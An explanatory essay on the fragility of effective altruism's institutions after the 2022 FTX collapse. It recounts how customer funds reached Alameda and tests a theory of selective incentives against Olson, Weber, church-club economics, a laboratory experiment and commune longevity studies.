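# Why effective altruism's institutions were fragile: private benefits, religious features and the FTX collapse of 2022

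## What is effective altruism, and what happened to it in November 2022?

Effective altruism is the project of using evidence and reason to find the ways of doing the most good and acting on them, and the movement that grew up around it. Its members mostly contribute by donating money or choosing careers they expect to do a lot of good. The movement formed in the late 2000s, chiefly around Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area, and took its name in 2011. In November 2022 its second-largest funder, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went bankrupt. A jury later found that Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, had defrauded customers, investors and lenders of billions of dollars.

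### The founding ideas

Effective altruism's philosophical starting point is "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", a 1972 essay by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. Singer argues that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medicine are bad, and that if we can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should wade in, even if it ruins a good suit. In his view distance makes no moral difference, so a person who could save a stranger's life abroad for the price of the suit has the same duty. Nearly all the difficulty is in the second premise, which at full strength asks people to keep giving until another gift would mean sacrificing something as important as what it prevents. Effective altruists disagree about how much of this to accept. Some think they should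 do the most good they can with everything they have, while others think only that whatever they set aside for doing good should do as much good as possible.

Singer's argument leaves open where the money should go, and effective altruists added a method for deciding. They compare charities by how much each improves lives per dollar, and they compare whole causes by three tests: how large the problem is, how much additional effort would do to solve it, and how much money and attention it already gets. They care about what the next dollar would achieve, so they would not send more money to a superb charity that already has all it can use. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) uses interviews and documents to study this ranking work, and finds its practitioners fairly candid about its limits. In 2012, for example,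 the pledge organisation Giving What We Can revised its 2009 estimate for deworming pills after outside reviewers found errors in the underlying figures. Critics object less to the arithmetic than to what it leaves out, since a method built for comparing donations is of little use for assessing political change.

Two practices followed: pledging to give away 10 per cent of one's income, and "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the salary. Bankman-Fried was earning to give before he was famous. After graduating in physics from MIT in 2014, he worked for the trading firm Jane Street and gave away about half of his pay.

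Longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, came to prominence later. It extends Singer's reasoning that a person's welfare counts equally wherever they live, adding that it should also count equally whenever they live. Because future people may vastly outnumber those alive now, even a small cut in the chance of human extinction might be worth more than saving a great many lives today. This argument drew money and people towards work on the risks from engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. It also took the movement away from the kind of evidence it had begun with, because nobody can run a trial on extinction. One interviewee told Taillandier and colleagues that such large expected values "are kind of like magic numbers".

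### The organisations and who paid for them

GiveWell came first. Elie Hassenfeld and Holden Karnofsky, who had worked in hedge funds, set it up in 2007 to find the charities that did the most with a donation, and by its own account it directed more than $140 million to such charities in 2018. Open Philanthropy began as GiveWell Labs, a research project within GiveWell, and then became independent. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, a former journalist, who intend to give away most of their fortune.

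The Oxford side of the movement began in 2009, when the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can. 80,000 Hours, named after the rough number of hours in a working life, followed. In 2011 the two organizations decided to share an umbrella body and held a vote on what to call it. "Centre for Effective Altruism" won, which gave the movement its name.

| Organisation | What it does | Who paid for it, up to 2022 |
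|---|---|---|
| GiveWell | Researches charities, mostly in global health, and recommends a few to donors | Individual donors, Moskovitz and Tuna |
| Giving What We Can | Runs the 10 per cent pledge | Donors, Open Philanthropy among them |
| 80,000 Hours | Gives free advice on careers that do good | Mainly Open Philanthropy |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | Runs conferences and an online forum, supports local and university groups | Mainly Open Philanthropy |
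| Effective Ventures | Legally houses the Centre, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and other projects | The donors to those projects, including FTX's charitable arm in 2022 |
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | Makes grants in global health, animal welfare, biosecurity and AI safety | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| FTX Future Fund | Made grants for the long-term future | Bankman-Fried |

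Effective Ventures was a pair of charities, one British and one American. A project such as 80,000 Hours had its own director, staff and reputation, but it was legally part of Effective Ventures, whose trustees were responsible for it and whose accounts held its money. A legal claim against Effective Ventures was therefore a problem for all its projects.

The FTX Future Fund opened in 2022 with MacAskill among its advisers, and by 1 September it had committed about $160 million.

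### How customer money reached Alameda Research

Bankman-Fried left Jane Street in 2017, worked for a few weeks at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and in November co-founded Alameda Research, a firm that traded cryptocurrency for its own profit, risking money it owned or had borrowed. By 2021 he owned about 90 per cent of it. In 2019 he started FTX, a marketplace where customers deposited dollars or cryptocurrency in order to trade. He repeatedly promised that FTX kept their deposits safe and separate from the company's own assets.

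Deposits reached Alameda by two routes, the simpler of which was through bank accounts. At first FTX had no bank account of its own, so customers wired dollar deposits to accounts that Alameda controlled. One of these belonged to an Alameda subsidiary called North Dimension, whose website purported to sell laptops and phones, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of the allegations. FTX showed the dollars in customers' balances, but Alameda held the money and spent it. The debt, recorded in an obscure internal account, reached about $8 billion.

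The other route was in the exchange's software. FTX let customers borrow from one another to trade if they put up collateral, and when a borrower's collateral fell too low, the system automatically sold the borrower's holdings. Alameda was exempt. *How SBF allegedly used his hedge fund as his "personal piggy bank"* (del Valle, 2022) reported from the regulators' case that in August 2019, about four months after FTX began, Bankman-Fried had code written that let Alameda's account go below zero. An account below zero has taken out more than it put in, and the difference could only come from other customers' deposits. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, called this an "essentially unlimited line of credit" in its complaint and alleged that only a small circle of insiders knew of it (CFTC, 2022). According to the Securities and Exchange Commission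 (SEC), Bankman-Fried told investors that Alameda was "just another platform customer with no special privileges".

Alameda used the money for investments, property and political donations, and above all to repay its lenders after cryptocurrency prices fell in May and June 2022. At his trial, Bankman-Fried said that he had asked only for a feature to stop FTX's software from liquidating Alameda by mistake, that he knew Alameda had borrowed around $2 billion through it, and that he did not understand what had happened to the bank deposits until the autumn of 2022. Some former colleagues conceded that he might not have known exactly how the deposits were being processed. But they also testified that he was the one person in charge of both firms, and three of them, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, said that he had directed them to commit the fraud.

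### 2 to 11 November 2022

On 2 November the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's balance sheet. About 40 per cent of the firm's $14.6 billion in assets was FTT, a token that FTX itself had issued. This was alarming because FTT had value only as long as people had confidence in FTX, so this reserve would become worthless just when Alameda needed it to cover its debts.

By 7 November Changpeng Zhao, the head of the rival exchange Binance, had announced that his firm would sell its FTT tokens, worth roughly $529 million, which it had received when FTX bought back Binance's stake. Few people traded the token, so a sale that size was bound to lower the price. Ellison, who ran Alameda, publicly offered to buy all of Binance's tokens at $22 each. Traders guessed from the offer that Alameda had loans that would fail below that price. Customers withdrew about $6 billion. Bankman-Fried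 wrote on Twitter, "FTX is fine. Assets are fine."

On 8 November Bankman-Fried and Zhao announced a non-binding agreement for Binance to buy FTX. FTT lost 80 per cent of its value that day. On 9 November Binance withdrew after reviewing FTX's books, citing ongoing investigations and reports of mishandled customer funds, and FTX said on its website that it was not processing withdrawals. On 10 November Bankman-Fried said he was trying to raise emergency money and that Alameda would stop trading. The Bahamas, where FTX had its headquarters, froze the assets of one of its subsidiaries, and the staff of the Future Fund resigned together.

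On 11 November, nine days after the CoinDesk article, FTX, Alameda and more than a hundred related companies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware. Bankman-Fried resigned, and John J. Ray III, who had overseen the winding-up of the energy company Enron, took over. Ray soon told the bankruptcy court that he had never in his career seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls".

Police in the Bahamas arrested Bankman-Fried on 12 December 2022. A New York jury convicted him on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy on 2 November 2023. On 28 March 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit more than $11 billion (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*). Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders (Neumeister,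 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*).

On appeal, Bankman-Fried argued that the judge should have let him show the jury that his investments were sound and that FTX could in time have repaid everyone. Three Second Circuit judges rejected this argument on 12 June 2026 in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026). They reasoned that he had defrauded customers the moment he moved their money to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money", as quoted in ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026). In September he asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and his petition also challenges the forfeiture as an unconstitutional fine, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*.

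EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026) reports that the bankruptcy estate has paid customers 105 per cent of the value of their allowed claims. But the court fixed that value at the prices of 11 November 2022, when bitcoin was near a two-year low, so customers who had held coins missed the later rise. In the week of the collapse, nobody could have counted on repayment. The charities that had taken Bankman-Fried's grants knew only that their donor was ruined and that the money might have belonged to someone else.

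### Three things that can be fragile

The effective altruism movement is a set of organisations, a community of people, and a flow of money and work towards certain causes, so calling it fragile can mean at least three different things.

The organisations are legal bodies with trustees, payrolls and bank accounts, and they can fail through insolvency, lawsuits or the loss of their staff. The community is the people who think of themselves as effective altruists, go to the conferences, share houses and keep their pledges. In the surveys that Taillandier and colleagues cite, they are very highly educated and mostly between 25 and 34, an age when jobs, cities and convictions change easily. Such a community can shrink without any dramatic event, as members leave and fewer newcomers replace them. The flow is what reaches the causes themselves, in the form of bed nets bought, research paid for,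 and people working on pandemics, farm animals or AI.

These can fare differently. Effective Ventures could close and 80,000 Hours could continue with the same staff under a new legal parent. Moskovitz and Tuna could keep paying for malaria nets even if every university group folded. Friends could keep meeting and donating after the organisations that introduced them had closed. Evidence about one is therefore weak evidence about the others, so the following sections treat them separately.

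The argument to be tested is that a movement without durable private rewards is unstable. Conviction will keep people involved for a while, but unless they also gain something lasting for themselves, such as secure work, friends or help in hardship, the movement depends on enthusiasm, a leader or a rich donor, and may not survive the loss of any of them. On this view, the fraud at FTX was the shock, and the lack of such rewards explains why the movement was in a poor state to withstand it.

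## Why might a movement need to reward its own members?

People who want the same thing often fail to work together to get it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that this is the normal outcome in a large group, even when every member agrees on the goal and how to reach it. Later writers had to explain why large movements exist at all, and they mostly did so by pointing to what members get for themselves. The argument that effective altruism was fragile draws on Olson and several of these writers.

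### Free riding

Olson's subject is the collective good, a benefit that nobody can withhold from the rest of a group once someone has provided it. One of his examples is farm prices. A farmer who grows less to push up the price loses sales, but the price hardly moves because one farm is a tiny part of the market, and neighbours who cut nothing gain just as much from any rise. Every farmer can work this out, so the price stays low although all of them would gain from raising it. Economists call someone who benefits without contributing a free rider. According to Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources, Olson's claim soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

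The name is an exaggeration, since Olson made an exception for small groups. In a "privileged" group, at least one member gains so much from the good that he would pay for all of it himself. In an "intermediate" group, no member would do this, but the group is small enough for members to notice whether others are helping, and they may provide the good if they organise. Olson was pessimistic about "latent" groups, which are so large that nobody notices whether any one person contributes.

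Olson thought a latent group would act only if someone offered a selective incentive, meaning a reward or penalty that depends on whether the individual has contributed. For a strictly rational person, the incentive must be worth more than that person's share of the cost. The American Legion, a veterans' organisation, was one of his cases. When its lobbyists win a bonus from the government, every veteran gets the money, member or not. But only members and their guests can use the clubhouses, and only members get the group insurance. Olson concluded that the Legion owed its political power to these services, and that its lobbying was a by-product.

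Olson also described a group that tried to recruit members without offering them private benefits. The National Farmers Organization advertised that it would insure farmers' incomes instead of their cars, mocking a rival that recruited through its insurance companies. The organization had great trouble finding members, and its attempts to hold crops off the market failed. Olson wrote that if it ever succeeded without violence or other selective incentives, that would tend to refute his theory.

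### A group of 1,000

Suppose each member of a group of 1,000 can contribute 100 to produce benefits worth 200, which all the members split equally. If everyone contributes, each member receives 200 and comes out 100 ahead. But each member gets back only 200 ÷ 1,000 = 0.2 from their own contribution, so contributing leaves them 99.8 worse off whatever the others do. A member who holds back while the other 999 contribute comes out 199.8 ahead. A self-interested member will therefore contribute only if there is a private reward for contributing, or a penalty for holding back, worth more than 99.8.

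An altruist who counts the full benefit of 200 to the members as a gain will give up 100 to produce it, without any reward. A member who values others' benefits less than their own may also contribute. Let *w* be the value a member places on one unit of benefit to somebody else, compared with one unit for themselves. Contributing is worthwhile if 0.2 + 199.8*w* is more than 100, which is true once *w* passes about one half.

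Olson denied that unselfishness solves the problem. A man who tries to hold back a flood with a pail, he wrote, would strike people as more of a crank than a saint, because he does not perceptibly change the water level. A rational altruist would instead "allocate his philanthropy in order to have a perceptible effect on someone". This is close to GiveWell's advice to donors. A bed net protects a particular child whether or not anyone else donates, so a donor has little to gain by waiting for others to give. Olson accepted that his theory was "not at all sufficient" for philanthropic lobbies, whose members act on behalf of people outside the group.

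Longtermist work looks more like holding back a flood with a pail, since one person's effort barely changes the risk of human extinction. Olson allowed an exception here too, in a footnote on utopian movements. If members expect a nearly infinite benefit, he observed, even a minuscule increase in its probability could be worth more than their share of the cost. The longtermist argument has the same structure, except that the benefit goes mostly to people not yet born. Someone who accepts the arithmetic has a reason to contribute no matter how large the group is.

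So free riding is a weak threat to effective altruists' donations, but a stronger one to the oversight of their organisations, which includes checking the accounts, objecting in meetings and reporting misconduct. Olson's closest example is a company with thousands of shareholders. Together they have the legal power to dismiss the managers, but each owns a tiny part of the stock, and most of the gain from better management would go to the others. The typical shareholder therefore has no reason to challenge the managers, "however inept or corrupt" they are.

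Even altruists may stay quiet about fraud, as an example with invented numbers shows. A member of the same group of 1,000 finds evidence of fraud. If she reported it, she would lose a job and friends, a loss worth 5,000 to her. If people believed her, the group would save 50,000, or 50 per member. A purely self-interested member would not give up 5,000 to gain 50. An altruist who counted the whole 50,000 would speak up if she were sure of convincing people. But if she put the chance at one in twenty, the expected saving would be 2,500, less than her own loss, and she would keep quiet too. She might also reasonably guess that someone better placed had already looked into it.

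Hiring an auditor would be far cheaper. At a fee of 5,000, the audit would cost each member 5 and might save each 50. But members who refuse to pay the 5 get the protection anyway. The sociologist Pamela Oliver (1980), in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, showed that this problem is general. Supplying a selective incentive benefits the whole group, so people will be tempted to leave that to others as well. A group can escape the problem if one member is rich and keen enough to pay the whole bill, as in Olson's privileged group, but that member may be the person the auditor ought to examine.

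Oliver also corrected Olson on group size. In the example above, each member's share of the 200 shrinks as the group grows, but many collective goods do not work this way. A movement's good name may be worth as much to each member when there are 2,000 of them as when there are 1,000. Oliver reworked Olson's algebra and found that, on Olson's own assumptions, the terms for group size cancel out, so a rational member would buy the same amount of the good in a large group as in a small one. Group size still matters because people in a large group cannot all know one another, and a stranger's disapproval is easier to bear than a friend's.

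### Company and conviction

Rewards need not be money. In 1961 the political scientists Peter Clark and James Q. Wilson sorted the incentives that organisations use into three kinds, according to John DiIulio's summary on Contemporary Thinkers' *Political Organizations* page. Material incentives are money, or goods and services with a clear monetary value. Solidary incentives are the pleasure, status and companionship of meeting people in a group. Purposive incentives are the satisfaction of serving a cause or defending a principle.

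Olson thought friendship and respect can serve as selective incentives, because a group can invite a helpful member into its inner circle and shut out a shirker. He thought they worked only where members meet face to face, so a large movement can use them only by becoming a federation of small groups. The central body does something useful for the local groups, and they use friendship and embarrassment to get their members to contribute. Effective altruism's local and university groups, which the Centre for Effective Altruism supports, at least have this structure.

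He had more trouble explaining conviction. He allowed that guilt can count as a selective incentive, because only the person who shirked feels it. But he refused to rely on moral motives in his explanations, since nobody can prove why a person acted, and a theory that can always appeal to conscience is impossible to test. He had the same worry about saying that donors give for the sake of a warm feeling, because then no donation could count against the theory.

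Wilson asked how conviction, as a motive, affects an organisation. In The Regulatory Review's *Jim Wilson* (2012), Paul Quirk credits him with showing that voluntary associations have less freedom to choose their strategy when they recruit through purposive incentives, which appeal to members' convictions. Shep Melnick, another political scientist, gave more detail in a talk reported in Nonprofit Quarterly's *From Broken Windows to Community Policing*. Such groups ask each member for a small contribution towards solving a very large problem, and the paid staff end up dominating the organisation. But because the members care about the big issue, they push the group into aggressive positions, and the staff find it hard to make pragmatic decisions.

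A movement may need to reward its members presumably in part because those who joined for the cause have little else to lose by leaving. A Legionnaire who dislikes the Legion's politics may remain a member for the bar. A member whose main reward is pride in the cause loses most of that pride when a leader or donor disgraces it, and thousands of people can lose it in the same week. On this point, Wilson's account is more useful than Olson's for understanding November 2022, because Olson's does little to explain how a reward might suddenly stop being rewarding.

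The fit is only partial, though, because giving away 10 per cent of one's income or changing career is a large contribution. People who make commitments on that scale usually have some tie besides conviction that keeps them in the group.

### Outside money and paid staff

Olson wrote mainly about groups whose members want something for themselves. The sociologists McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, studied movements that rely on outside money. They were willing to assume that every society has enough discontent to supply a movement with supporters. If so, discontent cannot explain why some movements grow and others do not, so they looked at who provides the money, labour and facilities. Older Americans, for example, had trouble paying for medical care, but they formed groups to lobby for Medicare, the public health insurance programme, only after the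 bill was before Congress. A body set up by the trade union federation AFL-CIO organised them.

McCarthy and Zald called supporters who will not benefit directly from a movement's success its "conscience constituents". They hypothesised that the more money these people have to spare, the more likely organisations are to form to spend it on the cause, however poor the intended beneficiaries are. They said this in a sense "turns Olson on his head". It may be irrational for any one person to join a movement that is already fighting for what they want, but a group of well-off sympathisers gives an entrepreneur a reason to build an organisation on their donations. A small professional staff can run it with few volunteers.

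Effective altruism is close to an extreme case because nearly all its members are conscience constituents, people who support a movement without standing to benefit directly from its success. The people who receive its bed nets do not sit on its committees, and farm animals and future generations cannot. Relying on conscience constituents makes the movement rich for its size, but it also removes one reason for members to stay when they lose heart. A discouraged donor can stop giving, while a discouraged member of a tenants' union still has to deal with the landlord.

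McCarthy and Zald expected this kind of money to be unreliable. They thought giving to movements was a low priority for most people, something that "benefits from the satiation of other wants", and they pointed to American consumer groups that struggled to raise funds as prosperity waned in the 1970s. They also recorded a disagreement with the sociologist William Gamson. Neither side thought sympathy alone would hold supporters, but Gamson argued that it makes no difference whether supporters are working for themselves or for others, because a movement has to bind both with something besides the cause. McCarthy and Zald replied that it does make a difference, because the two kinds of supporter have different ties to one another and to other institutions.

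In *Economy and Society* (1922), the German sociologist Max Weber described what happens to the staff of a leader with charismatic authority, which rests on followers' belief in one person's exceptional qualities. Such a following begins outside ordinary economic life. The leader picks helpers for their devotion, and they live on gifts, sometimes very large ones, or on plunder, without salaries or careers. Weber thought that a few enthusiasts would go on like this for the sake of the calling, but that most helpers would eventually need to make a living from it, and would want families and a settled place in society.

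For that reason the helpers have an even stronger interest than ordinary followers in keeping the following going, which becomes obvious when the leader dies or leaves. They make it permanent by turning their roles into positions, with an income and rules about who comes next, so that somebody new can fill them. Weber called this the routinisation of charisma. Institutional crystallisation is a wider term for the same sort of change. It covers members as well as staff, and rewards that depend on a rich donor or a burst of enthusiasm as well as those that depend on a prophet.

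Permanence is not always good. Olson cites Weber on organisations that have lost their purpose but keep going for a while because an official depends on them for income.

### The argument, step by step

None of these authors makes the whole argument about institutional crystallisation. What follows is a reconstruction from their work.

1. Much of what keeps a movement healthy, such as honest accounts and competent leadership, is a collective good in Olson's sense: members benefit from it whether or not they helped to provide it.
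2. In a large group, most people will not go on bearing the cost of collective goods unless they also get something for themselves.
3. Clark and Wilson's purposive incentive, the satisfaction of serving a cause, can be that something, but it weakens when the cause disappoints or embarrasses its supporters.
4. Jobs, company and help in hardship can do the same work, but as long as they depend on one leader or donor they are likely to disappear with that person.
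5. As Weber saw, such rewards last when people attach them to positions, rules and funds that outlive any one individual.
6. Therefore a movement that has not done this is more likely to lose members and organisations after a shock than a similar movement that has.

The conclusion is that some movements are more likely than others to shrink after a scandal, so a single movement's decline or survival can't prove or refute it. Applying it to effective altruism also requires evidence that the theory can't provide. The movement's rewards must have depended on a few people or on enthusiasm, and it must have lost more than a better-rooted movement would have. Lost funding is an obvious rival explanation, because organisations that lose a funder as large as the Future Fund will cut back however warmly their members feel about them.

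I find the step about conviction the most doubtful. Salaries are a reward too, and they can stop overnight, while some believers carry on for decades without any reward. Olson knew that some groups kept working for causes they admitted were lost. He called this a labour of love and thought such groups too insignificant to matter for his theory, but a movement that needs to keep only a few thousand committed people might be insignificant in this sense and still last. Oliver suggested that ideology and selective incentives can partly replace each other, so a movement with a strong ideology needs fewer rewards. If that is right, we can't conclude much from a shortage of private benefits until we know how strongly the members believe.

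The argument is also about survival rather than honesty, and it gives no reason to think that a movement with secure jobs and a hardship fund would have been better at noticing that its donor was a fraud. Secure staff might find it easier to ask awkward questions, but they might equally have more to lose by asking.

### When rewards do harm

Rewards attract people who want the rewards. Olson's example is the American political machine, the kind of party organisation that used to run some big cities. Ordinary parties, which offer policies to everybody, had few active members and small staffs. Machines were large and well organised because their precinct workers mainly wanted jobs in city hall and knew they would not get one without helping. Judged as a lasting institution, the machine was a great success. But it served patronage at best and graft at worst, so anyone who wants a movement to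 last also has to say what purpose it should keep.

Movements can also find it hard to reward everyone. Oliver compared the cost of rewarding people who contribute with the cost of punishing people who do not. Suppose each reward or punishment costs 100 in the group of 1,000. If 50 members contribute, rewarding them costs 5,000, while punishing the other 950 would cost 95,000. If 900 contribute, the rewards cost 90,000 and the punishments 10,000. Rewards are therefore cheaper than punishments when a movement needs a few people to do a lot, and whoever pays for them will try to spend them on the few who contribute most. Prestige also tends to go to a few, because a title means less as more people hold it. Oliver thought this partly explained why volunteers often complain that fewer and fewer people do more and more of the work.

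Some rewards, such as a well-known speaker at a rally, avoid the problem because they cost about the same however many people enjoy them. But most such rewards are worth little to each person, and Oliver thought they could motivate only fairly low levels of effort. Punishments take few resources when nearly everybody cooperates, but they cause resentment, and a member who has been punished seldom becomes a trusted colleague again. A movement that relies on private rewards may therefore end up with a well-rewarded core and a large fringe that gets very little. In a crisis, the core might stay while the fringe left, so the movement would survive but lose many of its members.

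The last objection is that paying people to be generous can make them less generous, an effect economists call motivational crowding out. Lancker, Iyer and colleagues (2025), in *Do private incentives crowd out public good donations?*, tested for this effect with 2,058 villagers in northern Senegal. Each person played two rounds of a donation game with real money. In the plain round they received 1,200 CFA francs, about half a day's farm wage, and decided how much to keep and how much to give to a local mosque, school or clinic that the village chief had chosen. The researchers doubled the gifts. In the bonus round people received 1,000 francs, plus another 200 if they donated at least 200. Larger gifts earned no further bonus, so someone who already gave 500 francs had no financial reason to change.

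Among the 1,792 people who gave between 200 and 1,000 francs in the round without a bonus, the average gift fell from 441 francs to 386 in the bonus round, a drop of 13 per cent. Among the 116 who had given less than 200, it rose from 65 francs to 246. The bonus therefore drew more from reluctant givers but reduced giving among the rest, and the most generous cut their gifts the most. The fall appeared mainly when the bonus round came second, after people had already given without payment.

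The design has some problems. People had 1,000 francs in the bonus round instead of 1,200, so anyone who always gives away the same share of their money would have given a sixth less. Lancker and colleagues answer that this would have happened whichever round came first, and it did not. The order of the rounds was also not properly random. Interviewers were supposed to toss a coin, but 69 per cent of participants played the plain round first, probably because some interviewers skipped the toss. The result held among participants questioned by the five interviewers who split the two orders most evenly. Earlier field experiments had mixed results, and at least one found that payment made people more willing to contribute.

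The order effect is worrying for a movement that already relies on voluntary giving, because any reward it introduces will come after the unrewarded giving. Gallus, Reiff and colleagues (2022) argue more broadly in *Relational Incentives Theory* that the wrong kind of incentive lowers effort and also damages the relationship between the people involved. The Senegalese bonus, however, was a payment for the gift itself. A salary for an auditor, or a fund for members who lose their jobs after reporting misconduct, pays for work that few people were volunteering to do, so it has less generosity to crowd out.

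## Do groups that ask more and give more back last longer?

Strict churches ask a lot of their members, and many members think they get more in return than they would from a less demanding church. Iannaccone (1992), in *Sacrifice and Stigma*, explained in economic terms how they could be right. He treated religion as a club good, a benefit shared within a group and closed to outsiders, whose quality depends on how much members put in. For example, singing is better when the rest of the congregation sings, and a sick member gets more visits when others are willing to make them.

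A strict church usually gives its members a lot, demands a lot of them, and teaches them a creed. Each of these might help a group last for a different reason, but writers often treat them as one. If private benefits help, a movement might gain from offering jobs and help in hardship without strict rules or a faith. Heavy demands might help even without a creed, or only with one. Few of the studies below can separate all three, so it matters which one each study tests.

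### How a useless rule can help

Carvalho (2018), in *Religious Clubs*, uses the Summer of Love to illustrate what happens when a group can't keep out people who take without contributing. In 1967 students moved into San Francisco's Haight-Ashbury district and gave away food, clothing and medical care. The next year many of the arrivals had no interest in the ideals and came for the free food and rent, and the community fell apart.

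Suppose half of a club's members give 8 hours a month and half give 2, so the average is 5. The committed members value the club at its average hours, which makes it worth 5 to them. The casual members value it at half that, 2.5. Anyone who leaves can get something worth 2.2 elsewhere, so everybody stays. Now the club adopts a rule, such as wearing an embarrassing uniform, that lowers the club's value to each member by 2. Casual members would be left with 0.5, so they leave. The average rises to 8 hours, and the committed members get 8 − 2 = 6, which is 1 more than before the rule.

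The rule must be burdensome enough to keep casual members away once the club has improved. At an average of 8 hours, the club is worth 4 to a casual member, and a rule with a burden of 2 lowers that to 2, just below the 2.2 available elsewhere. If the burden were only 1, a casual member could get 3 by rejoining. Casual members would return until they made up about 27 per cent of the club and the average had fallen to 6.4 hours, at which point joining would be worth no more to them than staying away. Committed members would then get 5.4. A burden above 3 would leave committed members worse off than having no rule.

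The casual members lose a little, going from 2.5 to 2.2. Those who stay have a better club, but it is smaller, and its total work falls from 500 hours a month to 400. That is a real drawback if the club's purpose is to help outsiders.

A club that could check everyone's hours would require 8 hours, and one that could charge a fee of 2 would keep out the same people without wasting anything. Churches often can't do either, because warmth and sincerity are hard to measure and, as Carvalho notes, many religious groups have taboos about using money as an incentive. They can easily see whether members keep to a uniform, a diet or a day of rest.

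The example holds everyone's hours fixed, but a rule can also change how people spend their time. Someone who has given up the pub has a free evening for the choir. Economists call this effect substitution, and they call the departure of half-hearted members screening. Both result from the sacrifices a group demands, and the private benefit to committed members is one another's effort. The analysis doesn't depend on belief, and Iannaccone also applied it to fraternities, political parties and families.

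### The laboratory test

Strict churches differ from lenient ones in many ways besides their rules, so Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues (2013), in *Endogenous Group Formation Via Unproductive Costs*, tested the theory on students who shared no creed and did not know who was in their group. They put 120 students at George Mason University into groups of four and gave each student ten tokens to divide between a private account and a group account. A token in the private account paid its owner 1 experimental dollar, while a token in the group account paid 0.40 to each of the four members, or 1.60 in all. The group earned the most if everyone gave everything, but each student earned the most by giving nothing.

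In some rounds the students first chose how far to reduce the value of private tokens, to anything between 0.95 and 0.55. The experimenters grouped students who had made similar choices and applied each group's average reduction to all its members. Nobody received the lost money. A purely selfish student should pick the smallest reduction, and 69 of the 120 did so in their first such round.

Groups that accepted a larger reduction gave more. Among students who had already played an ordinary round, members of these groups put an average of 3.75 tokens each into the group account, against 1.34 in the other groups. Among students new to the game, the averages were 4.89 and 2.50. Very few free riders joined the groups with larger reductions. None of the 12 experienced students who had planned to give nothing in the ordinary round, whatever the others gave, later chose a larger reduction, compared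 with 56 per cent of the 25 whose planned giving rose with other people's.

Larger contributions to the group roughly made up for the lower value of private tokens. Students in the strictest groups gave an average of 7 tokens in the first round, compared with 1.92 in the most lenient. Four people who each give 7 tokens when private tokens are worth 0.60 earn 13.0 each, while four who each give 1.92 when private tokens are worth 0.95 earn 10.7. The advantage was smaller across all the groups, and the trend in the first round was only marginally significant.

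Aimone and colleagues then ran the game with 40 more students and assigned the reductions at random. In the first round, students assigned to the strictest groups gave 4.06 tokens, well below the 7.00 given by those who had chosen such groups and no more than the 4.50 given by students assigned to the most lenient ones. The benefit at first therefore came entirely from who had chosen the strict groups, not from the rule itself. In the second round the strictest groups gave more than the most lenient, 4.38 tokens against 1.83, which suggests some substitution, but each figure rests on 16 students or fewer.

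This is good evidence that requiring sacrifices from members can screen out free riders even when belief plays no part. It can't show whether such groups last longer, because each group existed for only one round.

### Communes

Researchers usually study group survival by looking at communes, because historians can often find out when one began and ended. The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter compared 30 American communes of the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries in *Commitment and Community* (1972). She counted a commune as successful if it lasted 25 years, and nine did. The successful ones were more likely to demand sacrifices such as celibacy, to make members hand over their property, and to hold regular group rituals. Kanter thought these practices made members more committed and that religion itself mattered less.

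But all nine communes in her sample that lasted 25 years were religious, as Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006) point out in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* Nine is very few to compare, and because all of them were religious, anything that tends to go with religion will look like a cause of survival. Celibacy may have kept the Shakers together, or people willing to be celibate may have been believers who would have stayed together anyway.

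In later studies, Karen and Edward Stephan examined 143 communes that operated between 1776 and 1900, and Robert Hine examined 17 in California. The anthropologist Richard Sosis followed 200 nineteenth-century American communes in a 2000 paper, and Bader and colleagues drew their sample from a modern directory.

| Study | Communes | Religious | Secular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephan and Stephan | 143, from 1776 to 1900 | 63% lasted ten years | 17% lasted ten years |
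| Hine | 17 in California | Lasted 20 years on average | Lasted 10 years on average |
| Sosis | 200, nineteenth century | 39% still going after 20 years | 6% still going after 20 years |
| Bader and colleagues | 454, listed in 1995 | 86% still going in 2000 | 78% still going in 2000 |

The gap is large in the older communes and modest in the modern ones. The number of survivors is again small, since 6 per cent of the secular communes in Sosis's sample is at most about a dozen.

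*Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) tested whether costly demands explained the gap. It used records of the taboos and rituals that 83 of the nineteenth-century communes had imposed, such as bans on alcohol, meat or outside contact. The religious communes had more than twice as many as the secular ones. Religious communes that demanded more lasted longer, but extra demands made no difference to how long secular ones lasted.

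Iannaccone's account doesn't easily explain the second finding, because it implies that a demanding rule should screen out half-hearted members whatever reason the group gives for it. Sosis argues that members of a secular commune can ask what a rule is for and decide it isn't worth the trouble, while a believer who thinks God requires it can't show that it fails. If he is right, demanding rules work together with belief, and a secular movement that copied only the rules would gain little from them. One weakness in the evidence is that a commune that folded after a year left few records and had little time to make rules, so it may appear less demanding partly because it was short-lived.

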